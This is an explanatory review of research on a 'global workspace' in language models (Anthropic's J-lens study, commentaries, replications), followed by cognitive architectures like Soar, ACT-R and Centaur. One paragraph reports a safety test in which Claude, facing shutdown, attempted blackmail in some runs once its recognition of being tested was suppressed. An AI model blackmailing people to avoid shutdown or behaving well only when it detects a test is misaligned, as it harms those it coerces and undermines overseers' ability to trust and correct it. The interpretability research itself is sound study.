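Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for a workspace in language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) started from the test that psychologists use on people, which is whether someone can put a piece of information into words. They then asked whether the patterns that pass this test in a language model also do the other jobs of a workspace.

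A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token. To interpret a middle layer, the researchers asked which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if they changed the list slightly at that layer.

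The answer comes from derivatives. Let h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the list at layer ℓ for the token at position t. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> on each number in the final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>, for all t′ ≥ t.

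To read a layer, they multiply its list by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W<sub>U</sub> turns them into vocabulary scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank the words that this activity tends to make the model output.

Averaging over a thousand prompts separates words the model could say from words it happens to be about to say. In a question about spiders' legs, the pattern for "spider" raises the chance of "eight", but in most other texts it doesn't. Such local links mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the general link between a pattern and its own word.

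Each token in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction in the model's activity, which the researchers call a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all the patterns formed by adding together a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a positive number. The researchers can split any activity in the model into a part that lies in the J-space and a remainder.

The J-space part of the activity is small. To measure it, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding vectors until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. They typically reached this point at about 25 vectors, which together never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the activity. Related words can be active together, so 25 active words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", for example, the lens already showed "whale", "fish"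 and "ocean". When the researchers gave the model a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at any one time across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer.

### Five properties of a workspace

The researchers tested five properties, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test the most basic, report, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

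This is partly to be expected, because the researchers had built the lens to find patterns that lead to words. The more informative experiment used representations of concepts that they had obtained without the lens. On average, only 6 or 7 percent of such a representation's variance lay in the J-space. Yet swapping this part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5 percent.

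The model could also partly control the contents on request. While it copied a sentence about a painting, the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 silently, and the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The copied text contained nothing about arithmetic. When they told the model to ignore a concept, the concept showed up less than when they told it to concentrate on it, but more than when they didn't mention it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

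To test reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated middle step. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

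Swapping the middle step, the animal, worked best about 17 percent of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has found the number of legs. It is also evidence against the possibility that the vector for "ant" already contains a little of the answer "6", in which case the model would not be reasoning from the ant at all.

A workspace should also supply the same content to many processes. When the researchers replaced the model's vector for France with the one for China, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. But across sixteen types of question, the standard swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for small numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the vectors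 for number words don't closely match the representations it uses.

The best evidence is that changing the J-space affects some uses of a piece of information and not others, as expected from the 1998 model, in which routine tasks run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

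The lens showed the word "Spanish" in all these tasks, including those in which the swap had no effect. Information can evidently be present in the J-space without affecting the model's output.

Language models can keep lines of text to a regular width, which requires a running count of characters. While the model was continuing such a text, no count appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

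### What happens without the J-space

The researchers also removed most of the J-space's contents at once by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of middle layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, since deleting those would have blocked the answer.

The model still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. With the widest band removed, its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell nearly to zero. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

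This looks much like the division between effortful and routine work in the 1998 model, but some results do not fit an intuitive idea of effort. For example, performance fell sharply on trivia questions but not on picking the odd one out of a group. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" tasks in a language model could be defined as those that do not need it. If researchers adopt that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space becomes true by definition, and experiments can no longer test it.

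The J-lens can also be used to check a model's unspoken reasoning. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs. After the researchers deleted the vectors for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model apparently behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

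### What matches the 1998 model

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment. The most enthusiastic is from Dehaene and his longtime collaborator Lionel Naccache, who call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" because it gives their hypothesis a mechanistic form that researchers can test. They are also struck that a structure like their workspace emerged during training without anyone designing it.

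There is good evidence of selectivity, since most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space and most routine tasks run without it. There is also evidence of broadcasting. The next processing block amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, relays J-space contents in particular. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the top 1 percent of these heads, the rate at which the model could report a planted concept fell from 54 to 9 percent. Disabling randomly chosen heads had no such effect.

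The closest match to the 1998 Stroop simulation came from an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower but not France. It then had to name either the country the passage implied or, in another version, a different one. Deleting the France vector from the early part of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to say "France", but made it fail about five times as often when it had to avoid saying "France". The Stroop simulation also relied on its workspace to hold back a habitual answer.

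Other features of the 1998 model have no good match in language models. Its workspace relies on loops to sustain a pattern of activity, whereas information in a standard language model passes through the layers only once per token. Dehaene and Naccache point out that successive layers can do some of what a loop does, and that the model's output is fed back in as it generates text. But the number of layers limits the first substitute, and the second carries information forward only one token at a time, although the model can also use its stored activity for earlier tokens.

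The 1998 model also had dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections. The J-space has no dedicated units, because its vectors are patterns across the same units the language model uses for everything else. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as an implementation detail with little bearing on whether machines can be conscious. That is reasonable for a theory about functions, but the dedicated neurons were among their more specific claims about brains, and the J-space provides no evidence for them.

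Ignition is the most complicated case. Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that the paper by Gurnee and colleagues had not shown ignition, and the team then added a test. They fed the model a blend of two country names, such as 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's activity changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, where the workspace begins, the activity jumped to one country or the other.

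A sudden choice between two countries is similar to ignition but not quite the same. In people, ignition concerns whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace at all, whereas every blend contained a country at something like full strength. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a better test, which is to show a model images at gradually increasing contrast and see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold. They interpret the new results as evidence of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people. By their count, the J-space holds about six ideas in total, compared with the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory.

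Their judgment deserves weight because they know the theory better than anyone, but they have also defended it for more than 25 years. They list ignition in the prefrontal cortex among the "now well established" signatures of conscious access and don't mention Cogitate.

### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, has less at stake in the theory. He and two younger researchers tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available Chinese model. They computed the lens from only 25 short prompts.

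Nanda's team got mixed results. Swapping vectors had a weak effect on what the model reported, and telling it to think of something had a moderate effect. Experiments with several languages worked. The model's layers also fell into bands, though less cleanly than in Claude. Experiments on planning rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to his team's errors or to the model being weaker.

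On questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that many of his questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, in which case a model could combine the two without reasoning through France. He thinks the timing evidence rules this out for Claude, but his own data can't rule it out for Qwen.

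Nanda was nevertheless convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the J-lens reads part of it. He gave no strong opinion on whether this is a global workspace. He was also cautious about the blackmail experiment, because deleting the vectors for "fake" and "test" may only stop the model from writing such words in its reasoning, and that alone could change what it does.

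Evidence from two laboratories and two families of models now supports the claim that models contain reportable patterns that feed into later steps. Most of the more detailed claims, including those about capacity and broadcasting, rest on Anthropic's work on its own models.

### An attempt to measure ignition

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, approached ignition from another direction, with twelve smaller models from five families. At each layer Rahbar trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover some fact about the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The probe's accuracy usually rises somewhere along the stack of layers. Rahbar fitted this rise with an S-shaped curve:

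accuracy(ℓ) = y<sub>min</sub> + (y<sub>max</sub> − y<sub>min</sub>) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ<sub>0</sub>))).

The curve rises from y<sub>min</sub> to y<sub>max</sub> and is halfway up at layer ℓ<sub>0</sub>. The index is β, the curve's steepness. A high value means that the information becomes readable abruptly, and a low one that it builds up gradually. When Rahbar shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the text, the average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, which shows that it responds to real information in the text.

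Rahbar had registered four hypotheses in advance, and none came out fully as predicted:

- Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, should have had the steepest rise, followed by ordinary transformers and then Mamba, a design without attention. Transformers did beat Mamba, 130.0 to 68.7, but Huginn scored only 111.0.
- Larger models should have had steeper rises than smaller ones in the same family. In every family, steepness fell again at the largest size.
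- Clearer input should have made the rise steeper. Several models had their steepest rises when Rahbar had masked much or all of the input.
- Steepness should have jumped during training at the point, around step 2,000, where models learn to continue repeated sequences. One model jumped at step 256 and another had no detectable jump.

Rahbar then measured Huginn across its repetitions instead of its layers and got 234.8, higher than for any other model. This fits the idea that loops help ignition, but Rahbar ran this analysis after the original prediction had failed, so the idea needs a fresh test.

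The failure of the third hypothesis is the most damaging. Ignition in the brain occurs when a stimulus becomes strong enough, so an index of ignition should not peak when there is hardly any stimulus. The scale is also suspect. By Rahbar's conversion, a steepness of 130 means most of the rise takes place within about three-hundredths of a layer, far finer than probes placed at whole layers can resolve. In addition, 23 percent of the fits reached the maximum value Rahbar allowed. Leaving those out widens the gap between transformers and Mamba, so the two designs probably do differ, but it is much less clear that the difference has to do with ignition.

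### Having a workspace and using it

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, raised a problem that affects the whole subject. Suppose that one module of a network stores who is holding each object and another stores where each person is. The network can correctly answer where the football is, but fails when the channel between the modules is cut. Two explanations fit this result. In the first, which He and Wu call recombination, the first module broadcasts the holder's name and the second looks up that person's location, as the workspace theory requires. In the second, which they call relay, the first module may have computed the location by some other route and sent the finished answer, which the second passed on.

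To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers insert a message from one situation into another, choosing the situations so that each possibility leads to a different answer. In the first situation, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is at the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers insert the message from the second situation into the first. If the message has no effect on the receiving module, the network will output "room". If the module relays a finished answer from the message, the network will output "kitchen". If the module takes Bill's name from the message and retrieves his location from its own memory, the network will output "hospital".

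He and Wu built a small language model for this test, with 6.9 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths). Its modules have separate memories and can communicate only through a workspace. The modules compete to write to the workspace, and each receives the resulting mixture. Across four trained versions, the inserted message produced the recombined answer in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without it. The message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up. When the researchers restored the module's original search but left the message in place, the original output came back in all but one case.

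Training could also change how a model used its workspace. Two models that differed only in their training data both answered almost every question and failed without the workspace, but one recombined messages while the other relayed finished answers. In another design, one module could read all the records itself. Two models of this kind hardly used their competitive workspace, although it broadcast to every module. When He and Wu blanked out the broadcast, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. When they replaced it with the broadcast from another situation, no answers changed.

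An engineer who builds a workspace into a system therefore can't assume that the system will use it. Removing the workspace is also an unreliable test of whether the system uses it. Models with a second route between the modules got only a few more answers wrong when the workspace was blanked out, although inserting messages into it showed that it was still contributing.

The J-space experiments hold up fairly well by this standard. After the swap from France to China, the model answered "Beijing" to one question and "Asia" to another, so later processes must have combined the new country with information about it, which is much closer to recombination than to relay. But He and Wu could list every route through their model, and nobody can do that for one as large as Sonnet 4.5. They name workspace-like patterns in large models as the natural next target for their test.

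### Indicators of consciousness

The usual way to connect such findings with consciousness is the indicator method, which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and many colleagues set out in 2023. They take several scientific theories of consciousness, work out which features a system would need to be conscious if each were true, and check an AI system for those features. The more of them it has, the more seriously they think people should take the possibility that it is conscious. They don't have to decide which theory is correct, but the method assumes that the right kind of information processing could be enough for consciousness.

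The list for the workspace theory has four items: specialized modules that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, broadcasting to all the modules, and a selection process that depends on what is already in the workspace. In their commentary on the J-space, Butlin and colleagues find that Claude only partly meets these criteria. Nobody has shown that Claude has separate modules, and without them it is unclear what broadcasting to all modules would mean. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know how content gets into the J-space.

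Butlin and his coauthors accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single stream with shared machinery, in which current contents influence later ones. The reportable patterns might instead be a loose collection that different parts of the model use in different ways. The broad influence of J-lens vectors does not settle this, because the lens selects patterns for their influence on the output.

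The method also has more general limits. Checking that a system has a workspace does not show that the system uses it, as He and Wu found. A system can also meet one theory's criteria for consciousness and fail another's. Recurrent processing theory, for example, requires feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones, which on the face of it excludes standard language models. The indicators are also reliable only if the theories behind them are, and two predictions of the workspace theory recently failed in tests on people.

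Butlin and colleagues raise another difficulty. Psychologists developed these theories to explain why a person is conscious of some things and not others. That comparison leaves out whatever all human brain states have in common, such as living cells or a body to look after. These shared features might still be necessary for consciousness, and a language model might lack them.

### Why phenomenal consciousness stays open

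The J-space results are good evidence for something like access consciousness in Claude. Their implications for phenomenal consciousness depend on the philosophical view a person already holds. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full explanation of access will leave nothing else to explain, so for them the evidence bears directly on whether Claude is conscious. They conclude that its organization is "not far from" the one underlying consciousness in real brains. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain but think the findings should modestly raise the probability of phenomenal consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that none of the work shows whether Claude feels anything. O'Brien and Opie's theory would still rule out any experience in Claude.

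Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness and removed part of the J-space as the models answered. The models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became flat and mechanical, as did their descriptions of the feelings of an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. Novelists can write about the experiences of characters who don't exist, so this ability doesn't show that the models have experiences themselves.

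The lens also has a built-in limit. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space by searching for whatever the model could put into words. This method would miss any experiences the model could not report, and the same words could appear even if the model had no experiences.

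## Fit to human behavior: what cognitive architectures predicted about people

Cognitive architectures are easier to score than theories of consciousness, where researchers disagree about what counts as data. Psychologists had spent decades measuring how long people take to answer, which mistakes they make and how they improve with practice, and a running architecture can produce the same kinds of data. Newell wanted a single architecture to match all of these measurements. The two most widely used candidates, Soar and ACT-R, approach this quite differently.

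### How Soar makes a decision

Soar keeps its perceptions, goals and intermediate results in working memory and stores its skills as production rules. All the matching rules fire at once, whereas many rule-based programs pick one and carry out its action. Soar's rules help choose an operator, a possible next step such as moving a block, adding two numbers or looking something up in long-term memory.

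Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains the cycle with a robot that has to build a tower of blocks in a particular place:

1. Soar adds the robot's latest perceptions to working memory.
2. Some rules propose operators. For every uncovered block that sits on another block, one rule proposes moving it to the table.
3. Other rules add preferences about these proposals. A preference can reject an operator (for example, one that would take apart the finished part of the tower), rank it above another, or give it a number for its expected reward.
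4. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure combines the preferences and selects one operator.
5. Further rules apply that operator, in this case by sending a command to the robot's arm.

Sometimes the robot lacks the knowledge to finish the cycle, which in Soar is called an impasse. This can happen when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences leave several operators tied, or when no rule can directly carry out the selected operator, such as "clean the room". Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate part of working memory where the same cycle runs to resolve the impasse.

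Suppose the robot has to reach a distant room and has no rule for choosing among the neighboring rooms. In the substate, Soar can simulate entering each one, determine which brings the robot closest to its destination, and create a preference for that room. This breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate. If Soar gets stuck in the substate as well, it opens another below it. Soar needs no separate planning module because it can plan in this way when it reaches a tie.

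Soar also learns from impasses by a process called chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and finds which facts in the original situation they depended on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The next time the robot is in a similar position, the new rule fires immediately, so there is no impasse.

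Soar's chunking implies that people replace slow reasoning with fast recognition as they practice. Soar's designers meant it to reproduce the power law of learning, in which people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury 2019, *ACT-R*). But Soar can use a new rule after learning it once, whereas people usually need repetition. To match human skill learning closely, researchers had to change Soar so that it had to learn a rule several times before using it (Laird 2021, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). Chunking is still used to build AI agents, but this result counts against its original form as an account of human learning.

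### How ACT-R chooses rules and remembers facts

John Anderson built ACT-R from a model of human memory, and memory is still its strongest part. The version he and his colleagues published in 2004 has separate modules for seeing, moving the hands, keeping track of goals and retrieving facts. Each module works on its own and puts its results in a buffer, which holds one small unit of knowledge at a time, such as "8 + 4 = 12". The production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. About every 50 milliseconds, one rule fires and changes their contents.

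Several rules often match at once, and ACT-R chooses between them by utility:

U = PG − C.

P is the estimated chance that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. ACT-R learns P and C from experience and adds random noise, so it usually, but not always, selects the best rule.

This noise helps to explain why people tend to choose an option about as often as it proves right, even though always choosing the likelier option would work better. In a 1964 experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one of them did so 90 percent of the time. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues modeled the task with two competing rules, one for each button. Their model reproduced people's gradual learning, and with more trials it would have settled at choosing the likelier button 86 percent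 of the time. They estimated only one number, the ratio of the goal's value to the noise.

For facts, ACT-R uses activation, a number that determines whether it can retrieve a fact and how quickly. One part of it, base-level activation, depends on when ACT-R used the fact before:

B = ln(Σ t<sub>j</sub><sup>−d</sup>).

Here t<sub>j</sub> is the time in seconds since the jth use, and d is the rate of decay, which modelers nearly always set to 0.5. Anderson and Lael Schooler based the formula on a study of how well the past occurrences of a piece of information predict that someone will need it again. If nothing else affects activation, retrieval takes

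T = F·e<sup>−B</sup>

seconds, where F is a scaling factor.

If a fact was used 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, these uses contribute 1, 0.32 and 0.10, which add up to 1.42, so B is 0.35. With F set to 1 second, retrieval takes 0.71 seconds. If another 100 seconds pass without use, the contributions fall to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, B drops to −1.33 and retrieval takes 3.8 seconds. Most of the loss comes from the most recent use, while the contribution of the oldest barely changes, which is why people forget quickly at first and then slowly.

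The current situation also adds to a fact's activation. If a person is thinking about two things that are each linked only to this fact, a typical ACT-R model adds 2. Retrieval then takes about 0.1 seconds at first and 0.5 seconds after the delay. The model retrieves a fact only if the fact's activation exceeds a threshold, and random noise in activation makes this a matter of chance. With a threshold of 1 and the usual amount of noise, the chance of retrieving the fact falls from 97 to 31 percent over the delay.

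In ACT-R, the boost from context shrinks when the things a person is thinking about are linked to many facts. If each is linked to three facts instead of one, the boost falls from 2 to 0.9. ACT-R therefore predicts that learning more facts about a person or place slows retrieval of each one.

### Three fits to human data

Peter Pirolli and Anderson tested that prediction in 1985. Participants learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practiced recognizing them for ten days. They were slower to recognize a sentence when its person or place appeared in three sentences rather than one. Practice shrank the difference but did not remove it.

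When Anderson's group later fitted ACT-R to these times, the correlation between the model and the data was 0.986. They estimated 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and responding, and 890 milliseconds for F. These estimates don't affect the correlation, because they only shift and stretch the predicted curve. A correlation this high is easier to get than it looks, because any model in which people speed up with practice would have matched much of the pattern. The steady difference between one sentence and three is more informative.

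The other two fits depend on detailed timing, which ACT-R took from another architecture, EPIC. David Kieras and David Meyer designed EPIC to model the eyes, ears and hands along with thought. EPIC assigns an approximate duration to each stage of a movement instead of simulating the hand in detail. For a key press, a rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire, preparing the movement takes another 50 to 200, starting it takes 50, and the finger takes 100 to reach the key. EPIC can fire several rules at once, whereas ACT-R can fire only one.

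Eric Schumacher and colleagues ran an experiment in 1997 that bears on this difference. People learned to name the pitch of a tone aloud, which took 445 milliseconds on average, and to press a key for the position of an object on a screen, which took 279. Doing both together barely slowed them, to 456 and 283. ACT-R can account for this result even though it applies only one rule at a time. In its model, people detect the position sooner than the tone, so the two tasks need a rule at different moments and seldom delay each other.

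ACT-R predicts a delay of up to 50 milliseconds when two practiced tasks need a rule at exactly the same time. Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues later estimated that this delay was probably 20 to 40 milliseconds. That is within ACT-R's limit, though they argued against a central bottleneck, so the data don't clearly favor either architecture.

The most demanding of the three was a simplified version of a U.S. Navy radar task. Sixteen people watched a screen, selected unknown aircraft, looked up their speed, altitude or radar signal, and classified them with a series of key presses. Over two days, the average number they identified per session rose from 12.1 to 30.4 of the 32 identifiable aircraft. Anderson and colleagues gave ACT-R the same instructions, translated into a stilted English it could process, and general rules for following instructions. With practice, ACT-R merged pairs of rules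 that fired in sequence into single rules, and it memorized where things were on the screen.

The researchers took almost all of the model's settings from earlier work and estimated only two, the retrieval threshold and the time needed to understand a term on the screen. The model's improvement closely followed people's on each part of the task. Its delay before the last key press fell from 1.74 seconds to 0.30, where only the speed of finger movement limited it. The model also divided its attention between the parts of the screen much as people did, once the researchers had excluded the 51 percent of people's eye movements that went to empty regions or off the screen, where the model never looked. People occasionally forgot their instructions, but the model never did.

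### Linking modules to brain regions

From about 2000, Anderson's group investigated whether ACT-R's modules correspond to brain regions. If each module corresponds to one region, a model that matches people's response times also predicts when each region should be active. To predict brain scans, the group assumed that blood flow in a region rises while its module's buffer is in use, with a delay of about five seconds. The group fitted three numbers per region for the size and shape of the response, but the order of the peaks and the relative areas under the curves did not depend on them.

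In one study, eight people learned an artificial form of algebra with made-up symbols, and the researchers scanned them on the first and fifth days of practice. The model predicted different changes in three regions:

- In the motor region, harder problems should only delay activity, because people press the same number of keys for every problem.
- In the parietal region, which the researchers associated with picturing the equation, activity should increase with difficulty but hardly change with practice.
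- In the prefrontal region, associated with retrieving facts, activity should increase with difficulty and fall with practice. It should not rise at all for problems that need no facts.

The scans agreed with all three, and the curves did not differ significantly from the model's. Activity in the basal ganglia, however, did not fit the model. Anderson and colleagues had proposed that this part of the brain selects production rules. Rules fire all the time in ACT-R, so activity there should have stayed level, but it rose during problems on the first day and not on the fifth. After seeing the data, they suggested that the basal ganglia might be especially active while people are learning new rules.

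Other ways of dividing up the brain may fit the scans equally well. In 4CAPS, an architecture by Marcel Just and Sashank Varma, when a function exceeds the capacity of its preferred region, it spreads to others. Taatgen and Anderson point out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures* that both approaches predict activity in more regions as tasks become more complex. The scans therefore support the particular algebra model more than the general claim that each module has its own region.

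### Can an architecture fit anything?

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit is weak evidence if the model could have fitted other results equally well. This is a serious problem for cognitive architectures, because a modeler can adjust the model's numerical settings and choose the rules and facts it starts with.

Modelers usually defend their fits by saying that they keep the settings fixed from one task to the next. ACT-R's rules take 50 milliseconds in every task, decay is almost always 0.5, and the movement times come from EPIC. The radar model is a good example of this practice. But two important settings, F and the retrieval threshold, have varied a great deal between models. Anderson's group found that they tend to vary together (F is about 0.35 times e raised to the threshold), which leaves only one number to adjust. Other settings also change more than this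 defense implies. In the 2004 article alone, the strength of a rule's starting estimates is 2 in the button experiment and 10 in the radar task.

Fixed settings also don't limit the choice of rules. In the Sugar Factory task, people decide each day how many workers a factory needs to reach a production target. One ACT-R model used two rules, which made an initial guess and then looked for similar past cases in memory. Another used five competing strategies and learned which worked best. The two-rule model was simpler and fitted the original data well, but it couldn't explain new data that the other model's designers collected. A modified version then explained the new data too. Both were ACT-R models, so the architecture had not determined how people do the task.

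Taatgen and Anderson recommend preferring simple models, having models work from the instructions that people receive, and predicting the results of new experiments in advance. The radar model met the standard on instructions fairly well. They admit that the field could not yet predict the results of new experiments in general.

Experiments can show that ACT-R is wrong, and they have forced changes to the architecture. Earlier versions had a goal stack, a perfect memory for unfinished goals in which finishing one goal automatically brought back the one before it. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton showed that people's errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, depend on how long ago they last thought about a goal. A perfect stack can't produce such errors. Anderson and Scott Douglass then tracked people's eyes and found that they often forgot a goal and worked it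 out again from the display. These results refuted the goal stack as a theory of human memory, and ACT-R's designers removed it and made goals subject to ordinary forgetting.

### Did one architecture unify psychology?

Newell wrote in 1990 that unified theories of cognition were "within reach". The best evidence that he was right is how much the leading architectures converged. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked on the architectures Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, proposed a "standard model of the mind" based on what the three architectures had in common. They later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition.

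The model has five parts: perception, movement, working memory, procedural memory for skills and declarative memory for facts. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, procedural memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory. That action may start a movement, a retrieval or a further step of thought. Planning and language have no special modules and have to come from long sequences of these cycles.

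Some of this agreement comes from borrowing. The treatment of perception and movement in both ACT-R and Soar came from EPIC, and Soar's base-level activation came from ACT-R. Because the three groups exchanged parts for twenty years, their designs would have become similar whether or not they were correct. But the borrowing shows that rival researchers found these parts useful, and by that standard base-level activation and the production rule have both held up.

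The architectures still differ in important ways despite their common outline. ACT-R's working memory consists of a few buffers with one item in each, while Soar's has no fixed limit. The lack of a limit makes it easier to build complicated agents in Soar but harder to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory. Laird considers this perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two. Nobody can automatically convert programs from one architecture to the other.

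Architectures are also a minority interest within psychology. ACT-R has a respectable record, with regular workshops and summer schools and, by Ritter and colleagues' count, more than 1,100 publications by 2018. Soar's developers have focused mainly on AI agents and only sometimes on detailed models of people. Learning either system takes a lot of work, so a researcher can hardly compare several before committing to one. Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, complained in 1998 that the field had too many brand names and should pay more attention to the mechanisms inside the architectures.

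Newell's claim that one architecture can explain the whole range of human cognition is therefore still undecided. If he also expected psychologists to agree on such a theory, they have not done so in 36 years. Ritter and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the project, concede that the goal may seem no closer than when he wrote.

### Centaur's predictions

In 2025 a large international team pursued the same goal without designing any memories or rules. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on the choices that people made in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, called the result Centaur and presented it as a step toward Newell's unified theory.

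The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The researchers wrote out each participant's session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw and which key they pressed. They left Llama's connection strengths unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They trained these to predict only the participants' choices, not the surrounding text.

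The researchers measured accuracy by the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over all choices. Lower is better. A score of 0.44 means that the model gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent on average, and 0.56 means about 57 percent. (These are geometric averages.) They compared Centaur with ordinary Llama and with specialist models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks:

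| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a two-option task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur predicted the behavior of new participants better than the specialist models did in all but one of the experiments compared. The researchers also had it complete some tasks alone, using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did.

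No architecture from the 1990s has predicted individual choices across anything like Centaur's range of experiments. But Centaur was compared with separate specialist models, such as prospect theory for choices under risk, so the comparison does not show how a single ACT-R model would have done. Centaur predicts which key people press, while ACT-R's best results were about how long people take, how they improve over days and where they look.

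### What Centaur's critics found

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on statistical patterns in the data instead of understanding the tasks. They altered the text of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version removed the instructions, and another replaced them with an order to always press J. In both versions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks, although in the second it should have predicted J every time if it was following the instructions. A third version removed everything except the series of keys the person had pressed, and Centaur still outperformed the specialist models on two of the four tasks.

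Xie and Zhu had already found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that Centaur kept most of its advantage when they removed crucial information from the instructions. This is weaker evidence than the test with only key presses, because a reader can often work out the task from the record of choices and rewards. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model that picks up on this has learned something real about people, but not how they do the task.

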